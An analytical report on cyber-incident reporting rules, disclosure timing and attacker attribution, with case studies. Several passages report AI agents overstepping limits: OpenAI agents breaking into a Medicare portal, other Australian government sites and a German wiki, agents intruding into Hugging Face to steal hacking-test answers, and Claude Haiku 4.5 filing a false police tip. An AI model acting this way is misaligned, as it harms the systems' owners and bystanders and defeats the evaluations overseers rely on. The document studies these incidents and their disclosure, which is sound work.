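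AT&T used this procedure in 2024. The company learned in April that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, but not the content of the calls or texts. The Justice Department approved delays on 9 May and 5 June, and AT&T disclosed the theft on 12 July.

A phone company's security data cannot show whether disclosing such a theft would endanger an intelligence source or alert someone under surveillance. Only the government can know that, so the company must report the incident early enough for the government to decide. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA) and four banking groups complain in their *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) that this forces a company to give federal agencies detailed information while it is still working out what happened. They add that a government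 shutdown could leave the agencies with too few staff to answer within four business days.

### A worked example: a courier company loses customer data

A hypothetical courier company is listed in New York and delivers parcels across the EU. An intruder copies a file containing the names, addresses and delivery notes of 300,000 EU customers. Most of the notes are probably harmless, such as a request to leave parcels with a neighbour. But customers can type anything, so some may have entered a door code or mentioned an illness. The company's logs show that the file left the network, but not what customers wrote in the notes.

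| Time since the alert | What the company learns | Which deadlines start or fall due | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours (Monday, 09:00) | A server is sending a large file to an unfamiliar address. Software isolates the server. | No fixed deadline has started, but the company must now assess materiality without unreasonable delay. | Whether the file held personal data |
| 6 hours (Monday, 15:00) | Investigators confirm that it held customer records. | The GDPR's 72 hours start and will end on Thursday at 15:00. | What the notes contain, and whether the intruder also took the key to the encrypted file |
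| 26 hours (Tuesday, 11:00) | In a sample of 2,000 notes, 6% contain door codes. | The company judges the incident significant under NIS2. The early warning is due on Wednesday at 11:00 and the notification on Friday at 11:00. | Whether the intruder can read the file or plans to sell it |
| 78 hours (Thursday, 15:00) | The file has not appeared online. | The GDPR report is due. | Whether the intruder has the key, and exactly how many people are at risk |
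| 97 hours (Friday, 10:00) | A retailer that provides a fifth of the company's revenue threatens to leave. | No new deadline starts. | Whether the retailer means it |
| 101 hours (Friday, 14:00) | Executives determine that the incident is material. | The SEC filing is due on the following Thursday. | Whether regulators will investigate, and what lawsuits may cost |

The encryption key is missing, and by Thursday afternoon the company still does not know whether the intruder can decrypt the file, so it has to report the incident under GDPR. If it knew that the intruder could not, it might reasonably conclude that risk to customers was unlikely. It can report an estimate, based on the sample, of about 18,000 notes with door codes and correct the number later.

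The NIS2 deadline is less certain than it appears in the table. The company dated its awareness from Tuesday morning, when the sample revealed the door codes. An authority might decide that the theft of 300,000 home addresses was already obviously significant on Monday afternoon, which would have made the early warning due on Tuesday at 15:00, four hours after the sample results. A careful company would send the warning on Tuesday, because an unnecessary short warning does it much less harm than a late one.

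For the SEC, the important fact is the retailer's threat, made by phone, to leave. The retailer accounts for 20% of revenue, so if the sales director thinks there is a 30% chance that it will leave, the expected loss is 6% of revenue. If the director has heard such threats before and puts the chance at 5%, the expected loss is 1%. Neither figure is enough to determine whether the incident is material, but executives could easily reach different decisions in the two cases. The security team has no evidence about the retailer's intentions.

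The executives may also have less time than the table shows. Article 34 of the GDPR requires the company to tell customers without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk, as stolen door codes probably would. Once the company has written to thousands of people, journalists will hear about the theft. Investors might then read about it in a newspaper before the company has decided whether the theft is material.

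If the CIRCIA rule were in force and covered the courier, the company would also have to report the incident to CISA. The 72 hours would start when the company reasonably believed that a substantial loss of confidentiality had occurred, which might be Monday afternoon or Tuesday morning. If it paid a ransom at noon on Saturday, it would have to report the payment by noon on Sunday.

### The costs of reporting too late and too early

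Late reporting hurts people who could have protected themselves. The courier's customers, for example, could change their door codes if they knew about the theft. Late reporting can also hurt the company. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority announced a €475,000 fine for the travel site Booking.com, which had reported the theft of about 4,100 customers' data 22 days late.

Late reporting also harms investors. The SEC cites evidence that it leaves shares mispriced, which lets employees, attackers and others who know about an incident trade on it before the public can.

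Early reporting has its own risks, mostly when the report is a public filing. SIFMA and the banking groups argue that disclosure during an attack alerts the intruder, draws in other attackers while the company is vulnerable, and takes staff away from the response. They also warn that it commits the company to statements about an incident it does not yet understand. Shareholders may later sue over any errors, and an insurer may cite the filing to deny a claim.

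The SEC narrowed the filing in response to similar objections before it adopted the rule. For instance, it dropped a proposed requirement that companies state whether they had fixed the problem. The SEC accepted that some risk of alerting an intruder remained, but concluded that investors' need for timely information justified it.

A company can therefore report early with little risk to an authority that accepts partial information and corrections. It has more reason to be careful with a public filing, because a correction does not reverse trades investors have already made. Software could reasonably prepare both reports as soon as an investigation begins, but the case for letting it send a report without approval is much weaker for the public filing.

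### What happened to two security chiefs

Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer in November 2016, when hackers told the company that they had copied its data. The theft affected 57 million passengers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and Sullivan had testified to it ten days before. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws. Sullivan also had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data.

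Uber disclosed the breach a year later, after a new chief executive had taken over. In 2018 it agreed to pay $148 million to settle claims by all 50 states and the District of Columbia. A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. On appeal, Sullivan's lawyers argued that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. A federal appeals court rejected that argument and upheld the conviction in March 2025.

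The jury convicted Sullivan of hiding a breach from the FTC while the agency was questioning Uber about its security, not of misjudging a close question about reporting. Software that processed the payment would have classified it as an ordinary reward for finding a flaw, because the FTC investigation was a matter for Uber's lawyers and did not appear in the company's security logs.

The SEC's case against SolarWinds came closer to punishing a judgement call. Russian state hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to the company's network-management software, which many government agencies used. SolarWinds learned of this on 12 December 2020 and disclosed it two days later. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security before the attack and played down the attack in the first filings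 about it.

A federal judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He threw out the claims about the filings made after the attack, finding that they relied on hindsight and speculation. He let the SEC pursue a fraud claim about a statement on security practices that SolarWinds had published on its website years earlier. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, without any penalty for Brown or the company.

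The dismissal should reassure companies that file quickly and honestly with incomplete facts, but they can still face other lawsuits. SolarWinds had already agreed in 2022 to pay $26 million to settle shareholder claims.

Four other victims of the same hackers, all technology companies, fared worse with the SEC. In October 2024 they agreed to pay almost $7 million in total over charges that they had minimised their breaches. One of them, Unisys, had described the risk of an intrusion as hypothetical when it knew that intruders had already taken gigabytes of its data. Two SEC commissioners objected to these cases, and the banking groups' letter quotes their view that the SEC should treat attacked companies "as victims of a crime, rather than perpetrators of one".

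These cases support the argument that a person must be accountable for a reporting decision. Prosecutors examined what Sullivan knew and intended, which they could not have done with a playbook. But personal liability can make people worse at the job. A security chief who fears prosecution may press for unnecessary reports or avoid writing down doubts that executives should see.

### The dispute over Item 1.05

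The banking groups first asked the SEC to repeal Item 1.05 in May 2025. In SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), they argued that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting to agencies that protect critical infrastructure. They also argued that the national security delay is complicated, that companies are confused about which incidents to file, that criminals extort victims by threatening to report them to the SEC, and that the rule affects insurance, lawsuits and candid discussion inside companies. In their 2026 letter, they added that financial institutions already face at least ten confidential federal reporting requirements for cyber incidents.

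The groups still want companies to disclose material incidents. They would rely on the older general duties to inform investors and on Item 8.01 of the same form, which companies can use for events they choose to disclose and which has no fixed deadline.

In Consumer Reports' *Opposition to repealing Item1.05* (2025), four consumer and advocacy groups replied that a company allowed to wait until it has dealt with an incident may wait a very long time, and cited an IBM estimate of 258 days for an average breach. They added that news of the incident might leak to journalists in the meantime, and that investors might react more sharply to a leak than to an orderly filing. On police investigations, they cited a survey in which only 28% of ransomware victims had contacted law enforcement.

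Criminals can pressure a company by threatening to report it to a regulator while it is still deciding whether an incident is material, which is when it has most to fear from a complaint. The consumer groups' argument that such threats should not work is therefore too simple. They reasoned that a company must disclose a material incident anyway and has nothing to report if the incident is immaterial. But the banking groups' main example of extortion is also weak. The ransomware gang AlphV reported the software company MeridianLink to the SEC in November 2023, a month before companies had to comply with Item 1.05. The gang was exploiting the threat of a complaint to a regulator, which repealing Item 1.05 would not remove.

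Both sides also rely on the number of filings. Companies made 17 filings under Item 1.05 in its first six months, some of them about incidents the companies did not consider material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for material incidents. The consumer groups counted 27 filings in the first year and took the slowdown as a sign that the guidance had cleared up the confusion. The banking groups reported that Item 1.05 filings fell by more than half in 2025, and that companies had made about 50 cyber filings under Item 8.01 since the guidance. They concluded that companies could manage without Item 1.05.

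The number of filings cannot be used to settle the argument, because nobody knows how many material incidents took place. A fall in filings might mean that companies have stopped reporting trivial incidents, or that they have become better at finding reasons not to report serious ones.

The SEC had not granted the petition by April 2026, when the banking groups repeated their request in a comment on its wider review of disclosure rules. The SEC is going through those rules line by line, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026), and its chair, Paul Atkins, wants materiality to be the only standard for disclosure. Repealing Item 1.05 would remove the four-day deadline and the separate filing. Companies would still have to decide whether an incident was material, but they would have more freedom over when to announce it.

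## Deciding whom to tell, when and through which channel

Reporting laws specify whom an organisation must tell and by when, but they leave many other notifications to its judgement. In September 2026 the American company OpenAI told an Australian government agency that one of its AI agents had broken into a government website. Australia had no mandatory scheme for reporting cyber incidents caused by AI, so OpenAI had to decide for itself whom to tell, how soon and through which channel. The prime minister later criticised the delay and the choice of channel.

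### How the news reached the prime minister

On 23 November the Australian government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Many reports date the intrusion to 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States.

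OpenAI did not notice the Medicare intrusion for weeks. In July, after other OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company began reviewing its earlier training and test runs. Its security team had recorded the Medicare intrusion by 12 August.

At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where the public can report security flaws. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and evidence. Services Australia has a security operations centre staffed day and night, but the agency checked this mailbox only once a day. Staff found the email on the afternoon of 11 September and spent the next few days confirming that the flaw was real. The news reached the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

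| Period | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not found the intrusion |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told Services Australia |
| 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | The email sat unread |
| 11 to 19 September | 8 days | Services Australia checked the flaw, and the news moved up through the government |
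| 19 to 24 September | 5 days | Officials questioned OpenAI and prepared to go public |

The Australian government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Officials also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. On 24 September, Australian time, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach himself in New York, where he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were attending the UN General Assembly. He said the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government and called the way it had done so unacceptable.

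### Why OpenAI's staff wrote to a mailbox for security flaws

Researchers who find a weakness in someone else's system normally report it privately to its technical staff through a security mailbox, because a wider announcement could help attackers before anyone has fixed it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) follows this custom. Under the policy, security mailboxes are the preferred channel, first reports are private, and staff must validate each finding before sending it. The email in this case closely fits the policy, though nothing in the public record shows that staff consulted it.

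The policy covers weaknesses that OpenAI discovers in other people's software. But in June, OpenAI's own system used a weakness to enter a government server. The email disclosed this but was written as a flaw report, and Services Australia handled it as one. Its staff tested whether the flaw existed, which is the right first step with a tip from a stranger. They would probably have acted differently if an OpenAI executive had called to say that the company's agent had been inside the portal.

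OpenAI could have sent two messages. The agency's security staff needed the technical details because they had to repair the portal. Someone who could brief ministers needed to know that an American company's agent had entered an Australian government system, and the message to that person could have left out anything useful to an attacker.

OpenAI's agents obtained data, some of it non-public, from at least five federal and state websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Technical staff at one agency would have had little reason to know about the incidents at other agencies, but a national coordinator could have seen that they were connected.

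Waiting also left the flaw open for anyone else to find. Telling Australia sooner would not have stopped the agent's run, which was already over, but Services Australia could have been repairing the portal during the four weeks or more in which OpenAI checked its facts.

The extra time did not make the first report fully accurate either. OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Its later apology, largely reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the items the agent retrieved. OpenAI could have sent a short notice in August, marked as provisional, and corrected it as the investigation went on.

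### A playbook might have rated the incident as minor

Many organisations grade incidents by how sensitive the data is. A playbook that did so would have given the Medicare intrusion a low score, because OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records, and the portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and the impact relatively minor. He also said, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, that the government was taking the incident very seriously.

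Ministers were reacting to facts that a measure of data sensitivity leaves out. Marles said the breach was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the government's systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) points out that Australians prize and trust Medicare, and cites an August survey in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. Canberra was already in dispute with American technology companies over its ban on social media for under-16s, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

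None of this was secret, though, and software with access to the news could have collected it in minutes. A simple rule would have been enough, without any forecast of Australian politics: if one of OpenAI's agents enters a government's system without permission, the company should alert a senior executive at once and telephone that country's cyber security agency within a day. The condition is factual, and software could often check it from the website's address.

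The case is therefore weak evidence that this kind of decision is hard to automate. A playbook with the wrong measure would have failed, but a better playbook was easy to write, at least with hindsight. OpenAI had some warning before the email, because the Hugging Face intrusion in July had already shown that its agents could break into other organisations' systems.

### People chose the timing and the channel

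OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the organisations affected. On the choice of channel, he said that people "were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, as quoted in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

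The tabled documents mostly cover the government's side, so the evidence about decisions inside OpenAI comes largely from Kwon, who had reasons to present those decisions as honest mistakes. Still, his account is specific, and no public evidence suggests that software chose the date or the address. OpenAI's policy also requires a security engineer to review any report of a flaw found by an automated system before it goes out.

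**The Medicare case is therefore evidence against relying on human judgement as well as against crude playbooks.** OpenAI had people in charge, with four weeks to think, but the specialists who handled the incident treated it as the kind of problem they usually dealt with. As at Colonial Pipeline, putting people in charge did not ensure that they considered outside reactions when deciding.

Services Australia might have benefited from more automation. Software that monitored the mailbox continuously could have detected a well-known AI company's report of an intrusion by its own agent and alerted the staff on duty at 2:42 a.m. A false alarm would have taken a few minutes of their time. A person could then have decided whether to wake anyone else.

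### What the notification led to

The Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered an urgent review of how it handles cyber incidents involving AI. It also began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence agency. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the taskforce would consider whether a crime had occurred, and the investigation would consider a referral to the police. The government is considering mandatory reporting of cyber incidents involving AI. Information Age judges that the breach has given the government more reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

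OpenAI's rival Anthropic had nothing to do with the breach, but the parliamentary inquiry called the chief executives of both companies, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Altman declined and sent Kwon. OpenAI also had commercial interests to protect, since it was trying to secure Australia as a site for large data centres, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*.

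It is hard to tell how much of this OpenAI could have avoided. The first known intrusion by an AI agent into an Australian government system would have made news however the government heard about it, and Marles objected to the intrusion itself. But by phoning early, OpenAI could have prevented Albanese's complaints about the delay and the choice of mailbox.

OpenAI's relations with the Australian government improved after the company apologised. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI admitted that it should have handled its response better. Albanese then said the company had been very constructive and open with the government since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

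### OpenAI's new disclosure framework

OpenAI published a general procedure for disclosing such incidents, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia and eight days before Albanese's announcement. It did not write the framework in response to the rebuke. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits.

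The framework followed criticism of OpenAI for staying silent about an earlier episode. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site in the spring and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. As in Australia, how staff classified an event helped determine who heard about it.

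Any employee can now flag a case. Investigators then assess what happened, what remains unknown, whether anyone outside the company was affected and whether to tell the public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

- OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days.
- It aims to publish cases that need a minor investigation within 12 business days.
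- Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may need to notify another organisation, have no fixed timetable.

The framework sets its shortest deadlines for cases that are likely to matter least to outsiders. OpenAI said the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare intrusion probably would have too. As with legal reports, there is much less reason to delay a private warning to the organisation whose system the agent entered than to delay a public account.

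The framework also has senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a case needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. These specialists may be the best people to judge what a model did, but not necessarily how a foreign government will react to the news. The published descriptions do not mention a role for lawyers or for staff who deal with governments, though OpenAI may involve them in practice.

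In October, Kwon went further than the framework by promising the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify the affected organisation even before it fully understood an incident. It had just done so with the New South Wales government, which it told about another intrusion within 48 hours. He added that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting because it would set clear expectations.

OpenAI had said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the company had signed a European code of practice that gives AI developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code offered a precedent for a deadline that starts when a developer becomes aware of an incident, though OpenAI could not have learned from it whom to call in Canberra.

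### Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police

A notification can go badly even when no data leaves anyone's system. In July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. It called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

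The Philadelphia tip had been marked as spam, so it may have wasted very little police time. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A false lead in a murder case could have cast suspicion on an innocent person, and the police could not rule that out until they knew the tip was false.

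The two months cover both detection and reporting, so the delay alone does not show that anyone at Anthropic decided to wait. Three days before Anthropic published its findings, its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company would notify the authorities within days of detecting misaligned activity. Such a promise does not shorten the time before detection, which made up as many as 54 of the 83 days between the Medicare intrusion and OpenAI's email.

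Software can help most with that first part of the delay. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time and that an alarm sounds if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. Faster detection gives people less excuse for calling late, but they still have to decide whom to call and what to say.

### What share prices show about reputational harm

Ministers' anger is hard to measure, so most research on reputational harm looks at investors instead. An event study compares a company's share price after some news with the price that the wider market would have predicted. For each day,

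$$\text{abnormal return} = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m)$$

where R is the return on the company's shares and R_m is the return on the market. The constants α and β describe how the shares moved with the market before the news. Suppose that α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market falls by 1% and the shares fall by 3%, the model predicts a fall of 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −1.8%. Researchers add up these returns over a few days and average them across many companies.

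The average effects of breach announcements on market value are mostly small. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan studied 66 breaches in *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (2004) and found an average loss of 2.1% within two days. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang examined 79 breaches in *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (2006) and found a loss of about 0.6% by the day after the announcement, but the effect then faded and was no longer statistically significant.

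How far a company's share price falls after a breach depends heavily on the type of data involved. Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003) studied 43 breaches in *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches*. Shares fell by more than 5% when intruders had reached confidential information but showed no significant reaction otherwise, though only a small part of the sample involved such information. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in a later sample of 188 attacks, in *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms*. Companies lost roughly 1% of their value when attackers took personal financial information but had no significant loss otherwise.

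A playbook that grades incidents by data sensitivity is therefore a reasonable first guide to how investors will react. It failed in the Medicare case because the important audience was a government. These studies are the wrong evidence for estimating the harm from a diplomatic incident.

Average losses can also hide rare, much larger ones. In September 2017, about six weeks after discovering a breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax disclosed that intruders had stolen the personal data of more than 140 million people. Its shares lost about a third of their value in just over a week. An executive deciding how to announce a breach has to consider the chance of a loss that large as well as the typical loss of a percent or so.

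The evidence on early and late disclosure is harder to interpret. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), Amir, Levi and Livne compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. In the month of discovery, share values fell by about 0.7% for disclosed attacks and about 3.6% for withheld ones.

The fivefold difference in losses cannot all be attributed to concealment, because companies have most reason to hide their worst attacks, and investors would have punished those more heavily anyway. Amir and colleagues think the results fit this explanation. The gap of 2.9 percentage points therefore combines the cost of concealment with the effect of more severe attacks, and the study cannot separate the two.

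An experiment can avoid this problem by keeping the bad news the same and changing only who reveals it. *Stealing Thunder* (Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen, 2005) did this with an organisation in a crisis. Participants found the organisation more credible when it broke the news itself, and those who found it more credible also tended to see the crisis as less severe. This is better evidence that disclosing first helps, but the participants were reading an invented news story and had less at stake than a regulator or a minister would.

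### Norsk Hydro's openness in 2019

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, is a popular example of openness after an attack. Ransomware spread through its computers in March 2019 and forced some plants to switch to manual operation. Hydro informed the stock exchange and held a press conference the same day. With its website down, it posted updates on Facebook. Senior managers later answered questions in regular webcasts, and the company announced that it would restore its systems from backups instead of paying the ransom. The attack cost hundreds of millions of kroner, but Hydro was widely praised for its response.

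Hydro told outsiders within hours, while OpenAI waited at least 29 days after finding the Medicare intrusion. But Hydro had been attacked by criminals and could expect sympathy, whereas OpenAI had to admit that its own agent was the intruder. Hydro also had little chance of hiding an attack that had disrupted its plants, and its working backups made it easier to make confident public statements. Its openness may have helped its reputation, or it may have been the natural choice for a company that was likely to recover well.

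Hydro's share price cannot settle the matter. Suppose a company's shares typically move by 2% a day for unrelated reasons. Over two days that comes to about 2.8%, far more than an effect of 0.6%. Averaging across 79 companies, as Acquisti and colleagues did, reduces the noise to about 0.3%, small enough for such an effect to begin to show. A single company's price can also reflect other news. Hydro, for example, had announced the appointment of a new chief executive the day before the attack.

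People also tend to retell the cases that suit their argument. Cases where a company was open and suffered for it are unappealing to present at conferences, and nobody can cite a company that kept quiet and was never found out. The Medicare intrusion could easily have stayed hidden too. Kwon agreed with a suggestion at the inquiry that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email.

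## Deciding whether to name an attacker, pay a ransom or act outside one's own network

Services Australia learned who had broken into the Medicare portal because OpenAI admitted it. Most victims have to work out for themselves who attacked them and then decide whether to name the attacker, pay a ransom or try to disable the attacker's computers. All of these actions affect others outside the victim's own network, so misidentifying the attacker can harm a bystander.

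### Technical, legal and political attribution

Technical attribution connects an intrusion to particular machines, accounts or people, using evidence such as reused code, server records and the hours when the intruders are active. Software can do much of this work, but attackers can plant false evidence. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained features copied from North Korean hackers, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

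Legal attribution determines whether a state is responsible for an attack. Under the standard text, the Articles on State Responsibility adopted by the UN's International Law Commission in 2001, a state is responsible for the acts of its own agencies and of private groups that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Tolerating a criminal gang does not make a state responsible for the gang's attacks, though it may breach the state's other duties. In practice, it is hard to tell whether a state is directing a gang or only tolerating it. Bryan Vorndran, then head of the FBI's cyber division, told a House hearing in November 2021 that the overlap between criminals and governments was "a blended threat" and that its extent was classified, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

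Political attribution is the decision to accuse someone in public. Governments and companies can accuse someone on weak evidence or choose not to despite strong evidence.

High confidence in a technical finding does not justify the same confidence in a legal one. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure which servers were used in an attack. If that is right, the analyst is 80% sure which group was using them, and if it was that group, 70% sure that a government directed it. The chance that the government is responsible is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 53%. Software that showed "95% confidence" next to the government's name would be badly misleading.

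A government that knows who carried out an attack may still keep quiet. Publishing the evidence can expose an informant or a tapped server, and an accusation creates pressure to respond. The accuser may also be doing the same kind of spying. In 2015, the US government disclosed that intruders had taken the records of more than 21 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. The director of national intelligence called China the leading suspect that June, but the Washington Post reported in July that the administration had decided against a formal accusation, partly to avoid revealing details of its own espionage.

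If a company's software announces that a foreign government has attacked it, the company's insurer may use that to argue that the policy excludes the loss. Merck's insurers refused to pay about $1.4 billion in claims over the 2017 NotPetya malware, which several governments had blamed on Russia, citing the policies' exclusion for acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and the parties later settled. Lloyd's of London now requires standalone cyber policies in its market to exclude some state-backed attacks.

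### What an automated accusation would have hit at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. The company had reported the intrusion to the police, but it named no attacker and said it did not know which model the agents used.

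The company's own AI tools went through more than 17,000 recorded events and took hours to reconstruct a timeline that would usually take days. They also mapped the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. But the records they had did not identify the agents' owner.

During the investigation, automated safety filters had already failed to distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face first sent the attack logs to commercial AI models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the episode on 20 July, when the public still did not know whose agents had broken in.

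According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to unexpected behaviour by models taking a hacking test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an outside storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigators had found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had apparently been in contact for three days without realising that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

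OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July, after what ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* called "days of speculation". According to OpenAI (2026), the models had broken in to steal the test answers.

Software that had accused or attacked whoever appeared in the logs between 16 and 21 July would mostly have hit bystanders:

- The storage account belonged to a user of another company's service, whose credentials had leaked onto the internet. The agents kept stolen credentials and attack tools there.
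- One relay for the attack was a container, a small isolated computing environment, that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal. The agents had broken into it. Modal's own platform was unharmed.
- The agents also used public websites for sharing code, capturing web requests and taking screenshots, without breaking into them.

Disabling the storage account would have done further damage, because the files in it connected the two investigations.

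The server name pointed to OpenAI, but it fitted at least three explanations. OpenAI might have attacked Hugging Face deliberately, criminals might have taken over an OpenAI server, or OpenAI might have lost control of its own models. Asking OpenAI privately would have been safe in all three cases because, unlike a public accusation, it would not have required choosing one explanation.

Acting quickly would also have gained little, because Hugging Face had removed the agents from its systems before it published anything. It was reasonable to let software block the relays at the company's own network boundary, but not to let it name or attack their owners. The company's staff deserve some credit for publishing what they knew without naming a culprit.

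### Albania's break with Iran

Public attribution can have much larger effects when the accused is a government. On 15 July 2022 hackers destroyed Albanian government data and disrupted public services. Albania was badly exposed because it provides 95% of its government services online, according to *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)* by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre. Albania severed diplomatic ties with Iran over the attack. American experts had spent weeks there helping the government, and the White House concluded that Iran was responsible, according to the Associated Press report *Albania severs diplomatic ties with Iran over cyberattack* (2022).

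Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama cut diplomatic relations with Iran on 7 September and gave its embassy staff 24 hours to leave. He called the response "extreme" but proportionate to the attack, as DW's *Albania cuts ties with Iran amid cyberattack allegations* reported. Iran denied involvement. No country had ever cut ties over a cyberattack, according to the United States Institute of Peace. On 9 September, the US Treasury sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry.

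Hackers struck Albania again in September, this time hitting a police information system. After investigating, the FBI and CISA judged in a joint advisory, *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022), that the September attacks were probably retaliation for the public accusation and the break in ties, as MeriTalk reported. Because the accusation and the break came together, nobody can tell which provoked the second wave, or whether it would have come anyway.

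Rama could have accepted the evidence without cutting ties, since governments often accuse each other of hacking and keep their embassies open. His choice depended on factors such as American support, Albania's membership of NATO and its history with Iran, which had long objected to Albania sheltering an exiled Iranian opposition group. Accusing Iran within minutes would have gained him nothing. He took 54 days, during which he gathered evidence and found an ally willing to endorse it.

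### The law on acting in another country's systems

Expelling diplomats is unfriendly but legal, so Albania did not need to justify it in law. Breaking into Iranian computers would have been different.

In most countries, a private company commits a crime if it enters an attacker's server without permission, even to recover its own files. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exception for victims, and bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 to give them a limited defence did not pass. Companies can ask a court for help instead, but court-approved action can still harm bystanders. In 2014 Microsoft persuaded a federal judge to let it take over web domains belonging to the company No-IP, because criminals were using them to control malware. Although people, including the judge, had approved every step, the seizure also cut off millions of addresses used by No-IP's ordinary customers.

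The law for governments begins with sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory, including the computers there. Lawyers disagree about what it forbids. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which experts wrote at CCDCOE's invitation, treats respect for sovereignty as a binding rule that a cyber operation can break. Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, and Liis Vihul defended that position. Gary Corn and Robert Taylor, lawyers with experience in the US Defense Department, argued in 2017 that sovereignty is not a separate prohibition but a principle behind other rules, such as the ban on coercive intervention.

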